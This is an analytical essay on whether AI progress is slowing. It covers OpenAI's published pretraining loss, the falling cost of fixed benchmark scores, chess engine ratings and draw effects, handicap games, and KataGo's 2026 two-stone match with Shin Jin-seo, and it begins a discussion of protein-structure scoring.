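If returns to pretraining had collapsed, the collapse should be visible in the loss. Laboratories rarely publish their losses, but in November OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on.

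According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing major results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend with one bend to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the AI100 panel's view that building AI with ever more compute and data is running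 into limits.

A fixed power law doesn't predict an acceleration like this. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each annual drop is smaller than the last. Either OpenAI's effective compute started growing much faster, or the company found a training method with better returns.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation for the break in the trend. *gw's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and benefited all at once from the research and unused computing capacity that had built up. The break comes at about the same time as a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research.

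A rough calculation supports gw's explanation. The fitted trend drops by about 0.12 between February and mid-November, so at least that much loss could still be removed in February. If the Chinchilla exponent applies and effective compute grows between 8.6-fold and 41-fold a year, that remainder alone should shrink by 0.03 to 0.05 a year. Before February the loss was falling by only 0.022 a year, although there was even more left to remove. The slow years may therefore have been the unusual ones. The weak point is the exponent, which comes from different models and text.

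Loss can improve faster without an equally fast improvement in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break matching the one in loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can be better at predicting the next token without getting much more out of a long chain of reasoning.

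Loss also doesn't depend at all on the reinforcement-learning stage of post-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, they could keep improving substantially even if pretraining stopped.

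### The cost of a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to fix a score and track the cost of reaching it. That cost can keep falling after the best scores have stopped rising, so a ceiling at 100% doesn't flatten this measure.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues found in *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (2025) that this cost has fallen quickly, though faster on some tasks than on others. For example, if the cost of scoring 75% on a science test falls from 30 cents a question to 0.3 cents in two years, it has fallen by an average of tenfold a year, even if the best score hasn't changed.

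Prices are an imperfect measure of compute because they also depend on competition and profit margins. Developers can also train small models for a popular kind of test, which lowers the price of a good score without making the models much better at other work.

The cost of a fixed score also doesn't show whether higher performance is possible. Perfect play in Connect Four would keep getting cheaper as chips improved, even though no program could play better. But falling costs do make further gains more affordable on tasks where performance is still far from optimal. If an improvement needs 90 times the compute, and the price of effective compute falls tenfold a year, as in the example above, the improvement will cost less in two years than today's performance costs now.

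## Chess engines since they passed the best humans

Chess has the longest record of machine performance above the human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and chess programs, usually called engines, have kept improving since.

### Ratings and computing power since 1957

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose from novice level to about 3,550, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase, to plan the hardware for beating Kasparov.

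In this data, computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Because hardware and software improved together, better software may have contributed more than the remaining 12% of the progress.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong user hippke, separated the effects of better software and faster hardware by pairing software and hardware from different eras. hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, a version of the leading free engine, until it played at Kasparov's level. At that speed it needed only about as much computing power as a desktop 486 processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had used 480 special-purpose chips. The comparison assumes that a human rating meant the same in 1997 as it does now. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, found that ratings have been stable since the 1970s.

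hippke (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, giving Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, about 200 times its original computing power. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest, which puts its rating at about 2,689. Its rating on the original hardware was 2,415, so it gained only 36 points per doubling of computing power. Stockfish 13 was still 941 points ahead on equal hardware, so software accounts for 77% of the difference between the old engine on an old computer and the new engine on a new one.

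Over shorter periods, the split between hardware and software is more even. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over that period, and hippke credits them with 30% to 50% of the progress. The range is wide because the two versions are 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests but only 379 apart on a rating list that covers many engines. Matches between versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate the gap.

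### Steady gains in Elo, smaller gains in pairs

Stockfish's developers test each new version against an earlier one in thousands of pairs of games. In each pair, the two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours, and whichever scores more than one point out of two wins the pair. The table's figures come from Stockfish's *Releases* for version 16 and from the release announcements for versions 17, 18 and 19.

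| Version | Released | Elo gain over previous major version | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 4 |
| 19 | later in 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The Elo gains have hardly changed, but the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost has fallen by almost three quarters. The developers may have tested each release differently, which would not be clear from the words "up to". Version 19 arrived less than a year after version 18, while the previous two releases took 14 and 17 months, so the lower ratio doesn't show that progress per year has slowed.

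Other testers find smaller gains. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, puts version 18 ahead of version 17 by 31 points in short games, 10 in long ones and 27 in very long ones. The best figure for the improvement depends largely on what happens to draws.

### How draws compress the scale

Draws pull every score towards 50%, which shrinks Elo gaps. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored only 58.5%, which is a gap of 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a gap of about 390.

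The share of draws also limits how large the Elo gap can get. An engine that never loses but draws 90% of its games scores 55%, which is a lead of 35 Elo points. If it draws 99%, its lead is 3.5 points. Top engines of similar strength now draw nearly every game from a balanced opening when they have enough time, so Elo can stop separating them even though the scale has no maximum.

Testers therefore often start from openings that give one side a clear advantage. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results, compares the two approaches in matches between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. Each engine had 60 seconds for the whole game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The table shows how 35,840 pairs of games ended with each set of openings.

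| Result for Stockfish 17 | Unbalanced openings | Ordinary openings |
|---|---|---|
| Won both games | 1,316 | 1,196 |
| Won one and drew one | 29,060 | 12,279 |
| Level | 5,269 | 22,234 |
| Lost one and drew one | 194 | 131 |
| Lost both games | 1 | 0 |
| **Lead in Elo points** | 164 | 72 |
| **Lead in game-pair points** | 221 | 205 |

The engines and their thinking time were the same in both columns, but the Elo gap was more than twice as large with unbalanced openings. With ordinary openings, 62% of the pairs ended level, compared with 15% with unbalanced ones.

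Unbalanced openings also have a soft ceiling. Stockfish 17 usually won from the better side and drew from the worse one, for a score of 75%. An engine that did this in every pair of games would lead by 191 Elo points and could extend that lead only by also winning from the worse side.

The last row uses a measure that leaves out the level pairs:

lead = 100 × log10((2 × double wins + single wins) / (2 × double losses + single losses))

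A double win means winning both games of a pair, and a single win means winning one and drawing the other. With ordinary openings, the numerator is 2 × 1,196 + 12,279 = 14,671 and the denominator is 131. The ratio is 112, which gives a lead of 205 points on a scale where 100 points mean a tenfold ratio, unlike Elo. With unbalanced openings, the ratio is 162 and the lead is 221 points. The two leads now differ by 8%, because the choice of openings mostly changes how many pairs end level.

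The game-pair measure has weaknesses too. In games of ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, it gives a lead of 185 with unbalanced openings and 155 with ordinary ones, so the openings still matter somewhat. It also depends heavily on the rare pairs the stronger engine loses. With ordinary openings, the result of 205 depends on just 131 such pairs, and if there had been none, the lead would have been infinite.

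### Time odds

Testers can also compare engines without a rating scale, by giving the weaker one more time until the match is even. The multiple of time it needs is called the time odds. The table shows Stockfish 17's lead in game-pair points as Stockfish 14 gets more time. The short games allow ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the longer ones allow six times as much.

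| Time for version 14 | Short, unbalanced | Short, ordinary | Longer, unbalanced | Longer, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 185 | 155 | 221 | 205 |
| 4× | 40 | 23 | 98 | 100 |
| 6× | 7 | −11 | 69 | 68 |
| 8× | −17 | −38 | 50 | 48 |

In the short games, version 14 needs between five and seven times as much time to match its opponent, which the project summarises as about 6. In the longer games, it is still behind with eight times as much. The project gives a factor of about 16 for these games, which requires extending the trend beyond the matches it lists. If extra time helps version 14 less and less, the true factor is higher.

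Time odds suggest that three years of better software helped Stockfish more when both engines had more time to think, just as the move from LSTMs to transformers was worth more at larger scale. If we treat the time odds as gains in effective compute, the software added a factor of about 1.8 a year in short games and 2.4 in longer ones. Elo gives the opposite impression, because with ordinary openings Stockfish 17's lead is 108 points in short games but only 72 in longer ones.

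### What a doubling of time is worth

The next table shows version 14's average gain per doubling of time, from equal time to eight times as much, in the same matches.

| Measure | Short games | Longer games | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Elo, ordinary openings | 41 | 21 | 48% |
| Game-pair points, unbalanced | 67 | 57 | 15% |
| Game-pair points, ordinary | 64 | 52 | 19% |

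With ordinary openings, the gain from doubling thinking time appears to fall by half in the longer games when measured in Elo, but by only about a fifth when measured in game-pair points. More than half of the apparent fall therefore seems to come from draws, though this split is approximate because the two scales don't measure quite the same thing. The rest looks like a real diminishing return.

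The smaller gain from extra time also helps explain why the time odds grew. With unbalanced openings, version 17's lead at equal time is 19% larger in the longer games, and version 14 gains 15% less from each doubling of its time. Both changes mean version 14 needs more doublings to catch up, and they contribute about equally. A large time factor can therefore partly reflect how little the weaker engine gains from extra time.

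The evidence on whether newer engines gain less from extra time is mixed. In a tournament of very short games with unbalanced openings, Stockfish 7 gained 38 Elo points from 20% more time, while Stockfish 15 gained only 25. In separate tests, every version from 5 to 17.1 played a copy of itself with 20% more time, and the extra time added 28 to 39 points, with no clear trend across versions.

How an engine gets its extra compute also matters. In older tests from the Stockfish project, giving the engine eight times as much time added 218 Elo points, while running it on eight processor threads added 179.

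### What rating would perfect play have?

Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player or engine will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4,000. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, believes that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a strong enough player can always force a draw. This is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but the number is a personal estimate and depends on the rating list. Some lists already put Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000, while the Computer Chess Index rates the stronger Stockfish 18 between 3,553 and 3,665.

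Other estimates extend a trend:

- One of Friedel's readers used the rise in draws as engines get stronger and have more time. Around 2010 this gave 3,800, which the reader now considers slightly too high.
- In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a user called Laskos extrapolated tests of the engine Komodo. At 3,700 to 3,800 on one widely used list, doubling the time would add nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself.
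- Jeremy Rutman drew a straight line through the draw rates of people and engines, which reaches 100% at 5,237.
- In a 2013 experiment by Ferreira, the engine Houdini gained about 66 Elo points for every extra ply, or single move by one side, that it looked ahead. It rated about 2,894 at 20 plies. Extending the line to 80 plies, enough to see to the end of most human games, gives 6,872.

The estimates based on draw rates differ by about 1,500 points, mostly because they assume different curves. They also share a problem. Two equal engines can draw every game without playing perfectly, because each may make mistakes that the other can't exploit. Laskos accepted that an engine at the estimated ceiling would still lose occasionally.

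The estimate from search depth is even less reliable. Games between engines last about 128 plies on average, and extending the same line to that depth gives an estimate of about 10,050. A straight line is also a doubtful fit, because Stockfish gains 191 Elo points from its eighth ply of depth but only 52 from its eighteenth.

A rough upper limit on the rating of perfect play can be estimated by imagining a player that chooses at random among three sensible moves, one of which always keeps the draw. Its chance of holding a perfect opponent for 40 moves is (1/3)^40, or about one in 10^19, which corresponds to a gap of about 7,750 Elo points. The random player is surely weaker than Carlsen, so perfect play should rate no more than 7,750 points above him, or about 10,600. With 64-move games, the limit rises to about 15,200. These limits are too loose to show how much engines can still improve.

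The game pairs provide firmer evidence, because a perfect player can't lose a pair. It plays each side of the opening once and gets at least the theoretical result both times, which adds up to at least one point out of two. So whenever Stockfish 17 won a pair, version 14 must have made a mistake that changed the theoretical result. In one-minute games, version 14 made such mistakes in at least 85% of the pairs with unbalanced openings and 38% of those with ordinary ones. Version 17 lost about one pair in 200, so it must have made such mistakes too.

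The endgame is much closer to its ceiling. Databases contain perfect play for positions with few pieces, and an engine can look up the answer instead of working it out. In short games, a database for up to six pieces added 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11 and 3 to Stockfish 15, but nothing measurable to version 17.1. (The last test read the database from a fast disk instead of memory, which may have hidden a very small benefit.)

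### A perfect player could rate below Stockfish

If chess is a draw, many positions have several moves that keep the draw, and in theory these are all equally good. A perfect player could choose among them at random. It would then be as likely to open with an edge pawn as a central one, and it would keep giving up small advantages until any further concession would lose. It would never lose a game, but its opponents could easily draw.

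Suppose a perfect player draws 98% of its games against engines rated 3,000 and wins the other 2%. Its score is 51%, which gives it a rating of about 3,007. Stockfish, rated several hundred points higher, would win far more of those games, even though it makes mistakes and would never beat the perfect player in a match. The 98% is a guess, since nobody can build such a player to test it.

Another perfect player could use Stockfish to choose among the drawing moves. It would set its opponents more difficult problems, win more often and get a much higher rating. Perfect play in chess therefore has no single rating. (Hex largely avoids this problem because it has no draws.)

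A player that knew its opponent's weaknesses could do even better by choosing theoretically losing moves whenever it expected the opponent to miss the refutation.

### Playing grandmasters without a knight, rook or queen

Handicap games reward this skill, and the best engines can still improve their results against people in them. The engine starts without one of its pieces, usually in a position it would lose against perfect play. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on a neural network, has several versions specialised for these games.

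Engines used to lose to grandmasters when they started without a knight. Komodo Dragon had the best earlier record at these odds in games of 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), a specialised version of Leela then played an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman under the same conditions, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

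The handicaps have since grown. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports three matches between the engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, Leela won 14–2 without a knight and 9.5–4.5 without a rook. It drew the match it played without its queen, which used even faster games. Leela also scored 75% in other blitz games without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

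In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to score more than half the points over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2,700, beat Leela overall, 20–14.

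Kaufman estimates handicaps in units of the "f" pawn. A missing knight is worth about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8, so giving up a queen for a knight is a handicap of about 5. On this scale, Leela's results kept improving long after engines had passed the best humans at standard chess, where humans hardly ever even draw against them. Kaufman expects faster progress in handicap games than in standard chess. But some of the improvement comes from a better understanding of human mistakes rather than from stronger chess. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping the position tense matters much more in these games than finding the best moves.

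Extra compute doesn't automatically help an engine play at a handicap. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes an earlier version of the engine that got worse beyond about 1,000 simulated lines of play. With more search, it found refutations of its best traps that a person might have missed, so it stopped setting those traps. Later versions account for the opponent being weaker. Such changes added hundreds of Elo points in about a year, though the discussion is tentative about these details.

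Handicap games also show how much people gain from more time. In a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, players with an average rating of 2,166 had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, the score expected of a player rated 2,321. Its results in blitz games against top-50 grandmasters correspond to a rating of 2,909, almost 600 points higher.

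The players in Jerusalem had about 24 times as long as the blitz players, so the difference comes to roughly 130 Elo points per doubling of time. This is probably too high, because many of them were juniors whose official ratings lag behind their real strength. But Kaufman's usual estimate of 500 points between the two speeds still gives about 110 per doubling. Stockfish 14 gained 21 to 61 per doubling in its matches against version 17.

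## Go programs and the size of their lead over professionals

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Black moves first, so White gets compensation points, called komi, now usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties, which compress Elo gaps between chess engines. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so a program's lead over people can be expressed either as an Elo gap or as the handicap that makes the game even.

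### From AlphaGo to KataGo

The table shows how the terms of play between programs and professionals have changed. The first two rows come from Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2015 | Zen, Crazy Stone | Professionals of the top rank, 9 dan | Four or five stones to the program | Some wins for the programs |
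| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | None | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | None | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | None | AlphaGo won 3–0 |
| July 2026 | KataGo | Shin Jin-seo | Two stones to Shin | Shin won 2–1 |

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. This result is statistically compatible with any Elo lead above about 600 points.

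According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, became as strong as ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training. ELF OpenGo was Facebook's reproduction of one of DeepMind's later training runs on thousands of processors. KataGo used about 50 times less computation, so its better methods multiplied effective compute by about 50.

Since November 2020, volunteers have lent their computers to KataGo's public training run, which has produced more than 106 million training games and was still making progress in late 2026. In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first version to support transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The run began switching to them in August. By mid-September the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the transformers, and they expected further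 gains from fixing those problems.

Better methods also helped before the switch. In March, an outside contributor released a strong network trained mostly on the project's existing data but with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network during training).

### Thousands of Elo points between networks

The KataGo project estimates that each doubling of speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points. A program would then win 70% to 81% of its games against a copy running at half its speed. Stockfish 14 gained only 21 to 61 points per doubling in the matches described earlier, but draws account for part of the difference.

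The estimate is meant to correct the project's rating chart, which compares networks that examine the same number of positions per move. Large networks take longer over each position, so the chart overstates their strength at equal thinking time. For example, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used two networks rated 13,489 and 7,098, a gap of about 6,400 points. The stronger network took 53 times as long to analyse the same set of positions. That is 5.7 doublings, worth between 860 and 1,430 points, so the gap at equal thinking time would be about 5,000 to 5,500 points.

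Taken literally, a 5,000-point gap means odds of about three trillion to one. Nobody can measure such odds directly, so the gap is estimated from a long chain of games between networks of intermediate strength, and small errors along the chain can add up. The project warns that its ratings might be mildly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. No professional has a rating on this scale, so the ratings don't measure KataGo's lead over people.

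### Shin Jin-seo's match with a two-stone start

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He played Black and started with two stones on the board, while KataGo got only half a point of komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, that this handicap is worth about 18 or 18.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts it at about 17.

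KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026). Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds of overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and the organisers stopped it from computing during Shin's turns.

The last column shows how much of an 18.5-point starting lead KataGo recovered in each game. The result of the third game comes from 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

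| Game | Result | Points recovered by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Shin resigned after 245 moves | probably all 18.5 or more |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

KataGo opened the first game with a move so unusual that Shin suspected the program was playing to exploit him. According to Morse, Shin then defended too much, and later attacked too much to make up for it. Computer estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start, but his chances began to slip after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102.

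In the second game, Shin steered play into an opening sequence he had memorised. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo. KataGo was therefore playing a professional who had spent years studying with AI and was stronger than Lee Sedol was in 2016.

In the third game, the most surprising, KataGo recovered only 7 points, roughly what White normally gets as komi. Morse doesn't believe Shin could have kept an even game close, though he notes that the result might suggest it. Shin had a large lead, so he could give up a few points on purpose to simplify the position. Doing that in an even game would risk losing it.

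### How thousands of Elo points can fit into two stones

Elo depends on how often one player beats another, while a handicap depends on the size of the winning margin. To connect them with a simple model, suppose the stronger player wins by 14 points on average in even games, and the margin follows a bell curve. The table shows how the Elo gap depends on the width of that curve.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Stronger player wins | Elo gap |
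|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 84% | 290 |
| 7 points | 97.7% | 650 |
| 3.5 points | 99.997% | 1,800 |

A 14-point handicap would make the game even in all three rows, although the Elo gap is six times as large in the last row as in the first. Beginners' margins vary widely because one blunder can cost dozens of points. Morse says a one-point mistake could almost count as severe at Shin's level, while the best programs commonly make mistakes of about a tenth of a point. If margins vary less as players improve, each point of advantage is worth more Elo between stronger players.

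If the margins in games between two very strong programs varied by only half a point, an average improvement of half a point would be worth about 290 Elo. Ratings could therefore keep rising quickly even if the best program's expected margin against a professional hardly changed.

The model leaves out how players adapt to the score. A program that is behind has to complicate the game, while a person who is ahead tries to keep it simple. But the model still explains why a two-stone handicap is compatible with a very large Elo lead, because 14 to 18 points is an enormous margin for a top professional to make up in an even game.

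Elo gaps also have to shrink eventually, even without draws. With a fixed komi that includes half a point, either Black or White must always win under perfect play. Two perfect players who swapped colours after each game would therefore each win half their games.

### What three games can show

Winning two games out of three is compatible with a true winning chance between 9% and 99%. In Elo terms, KataGo under these conditions could have been anywhere from 390 points stronger than Shin with two stones to 830 points weaker.

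Other results suggest that two stones is usually too small a handicap for professionals. FineArt, another strong Go program, plays them online with that handicap and usually wins about 90% of the games, according to Morse. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game against KataGo, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But Shin is much stronger than the average professional, and he had five hours, while the FineArt games are casual, with one minute per move.

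KataGo's time limit probably made a substantial difference. At 20 seconds per move, it had at most 41 to 48 minutes of computing in each of the first two games. Five hours would have been 2.6 to 2.9 doublings of that time, which would add roughly 400 to 700 Elo points at the project's rate per doubling. The true gain might be smaller, because that rate comes from games in which KataGo examined only a few hundred possible continuations per move. With four graphics cards and 20 seconds, it could probably examine many more, and extra search often helps less when a program already searches deeply.

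Lee Sedol's experience also suggests that time matters. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee recalls losing to AI programs even with a two-stone start, and later barely winning when the program had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. The games may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of how much time matters.

The organisers also turned off, or at least turned down, KataGo's handicap mode. The developers trained this mode with games in which one copy of KataGo could search more than the other. The copy with more search learned to choose moves that its opponent would struggle to answer. Leela's developers took a similar approach in chess. Morse thinks the handicap mode could have won KataGo the second game.

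According to Morse, the sponsors hope to hold the match every year and gradually strengthen KataGo's settings. They might next allow it to compute during Shin's turns and use its handicap mode. A series could measure the lead in stones much better than one match can, provided the organisers changed only one condition at a time.

### How far KataGo is from perfect play

Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone (about 14 points) of perfect play, and perhaps within 7 points. His main reason is that strong programs beat each other only by tiny margins. But close games between Go programs, like draws between chess engines, don't prove that either program plays nearly perfectly.

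If Morse is right and Shin is about 18 points behind KataGo, KataGo has covered between 56% and 72% of the distance from the best professional to perfect play. Both inputs are uncertain, and the calculation doesn't show how much computation the remaining points would take.

Husna and Müller, at the University of Alberta, tested KataGo on endgame puzzles where the best moves are known. The remaining contests in these puzzles are in separate parts of the board, so a program called an exact solver can analyse each one on its own and work out the perfect result for the whole board. In the 22 original puzzles, White moves first and can win by half a point.

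The table shows how often the stronger of the two KataGo networks chose a correct move. "Search" means KataGo examined 100 continuations before choosing.

| Positions | Number | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles modified for the solver | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Later positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

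The last two sets are much easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves. Even so, when KataGo played the solver from positions in the third set, using 500 continuations per move, it preserved the win in only 90.8% of games.

More search didn't reliably fix the mistakes. As Husna and Müller doubled the amount of search ten times, up to 102,400 continuations, the stronger network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a larger search. In another, it never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 continuations, and nearly all its search went into a losing move.

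KataGo's general gain of 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling doesn't apply to every kind of position. If the network misevaluates the positions a search reaches, searching more of them can make the program favor a bad move more strongly.

These puzzles are a deliberately harsh test because a half-point error is enough to lose. Errors that small are compatible with Morse's estimate of a few points per game. The network also dates from 2023. The experiment shows that KataGo doesn't play perfectly, but it can't show how many points it loses over a whole game, where the largest mistakes may happen much earlier.

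The KataGo project has built opening books, which are large collections of analysed positions, for small boards. To find overlooked moves, the project repeatedly excludes KataGo's top-rated move and makes the program search the alternatives.

- On 7×7, the main lines hardly changed in their first five to seven moves even when the book grew fiftyfold. The project suspects that most of them are perfect, but has no proof.
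- On 8×8, further analysis changed the verdict on several important openings. Most lines are probably still correct.
- On 9×9, the outcome of some openings is unclear as early as the second move.

In February 2026 the KataGo project made its 9×9 opening books about 70% larger. These books use a whole-number komi, so draws are possible. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the openings thought to be drawn were still judged to be draws, although some other evaluations changed a lot. The full board has more than four times as many points as a 9×9 board, so nobody can check KataGo's opening moves there against perfect play.

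The best available programs for a game can be further from perfect play than experts think. Experts once believed that Marvin and Softwari, two programs for the board game Awari, were nearly perfect. Husna and Müller recount that in 2002, researchers computed perfect play for every position and found that the programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. At 87%, a program would make about five mistakes in 40 moves, though not every mistake would change who wins. Until the game was solved, no opponent was strong enough to expose all those mistakes.

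### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Researchers have also trained programs to find KataGo's weaknesses. According to Husna and Müller, these programs won more than 99% of their games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when it used some search. They also beat KataGo at settings where it plays far better than any person.

These opponents don't play Go well in the ordinary sense. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a typical game, analysed by a strong amateur, in which KataGo quickly builds what looks like a decisive lead. Its opponent then sets a trap that a person could easily see and avoid, and KataGo's position collapses.

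The special opponent's 97% score against KataGo implies that it is about 600 Elo points stronger than KataGo, which is stronger than any professional. Yet a competent person should be able to beat the special opponent. A single rating can't describe such circular results. The KataGo project includes a variety of networks in its rating games to avoid them, but related networks may share the same weakness.

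KataGo's developers responded by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Morse says the most obvious versions of the attack no longer work, and that Shin didn't use them in the match. But Morse expects there are many other weaknesses, including some that people would find hard to understand.

The group behind the attack tested three defences in 2024: extra training on known traps, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a transformer network instead of the usual design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat all three. KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 has made it stronger in ordinary games, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect that the new design alone will protect it from opponents trained to beat it.

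## Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting

Programs that predict protein structures or the weather are scored against physical measurements, not against opponents as in chess and Go. Their scores can stop rising because the measurements are too imprecise to show further progress. In weather forecasting, there may also be a natural limit on how far ahead anyone can predict.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment is slow and expensive. The prediction task is to work out the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

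### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to determine. The organisers give the sequences to research groups, who submit predicted structures before the experimental results are published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with those results. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

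The main score for a single chain is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which runs from 0 to 100:

1. Lay the predicted chain over the experimental one so that as many amino acids as possible are within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about two thirds of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.
2. Record the percentage of amino acids within that distance.
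3. Do the same for distances of 2, 4 and 8 Å.
4. Average the four percentages.

If the percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5.

At the CASP14 contest in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best scores for each target above 90, and many predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

### Why a perfect prediction wouldn't score 100

An experimental structure is also an estimate. Parts of a protein move, and the same protein can take slightly different shapes under different laboratory conditions. Suppose the experiment has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.9 Å, independent of the prediction's error. The typical distance between the two structures is then

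√(prediction error² + experimental error²)

The table shows the resulting scores if both errors follow a bell curve in every direction.

| Prediction error | Distance from experiment | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Å | 4.1 Å | 43 |
| 2 Å | 2.2 Å | 65 |
| 1 Å | 1.3 Å | 82 |
| 0.5 Å | 1.0 Å | 89 |
| 0.25 Å | 0.93 Å | 92 |
| 0 | 0.9 Å | 93 |

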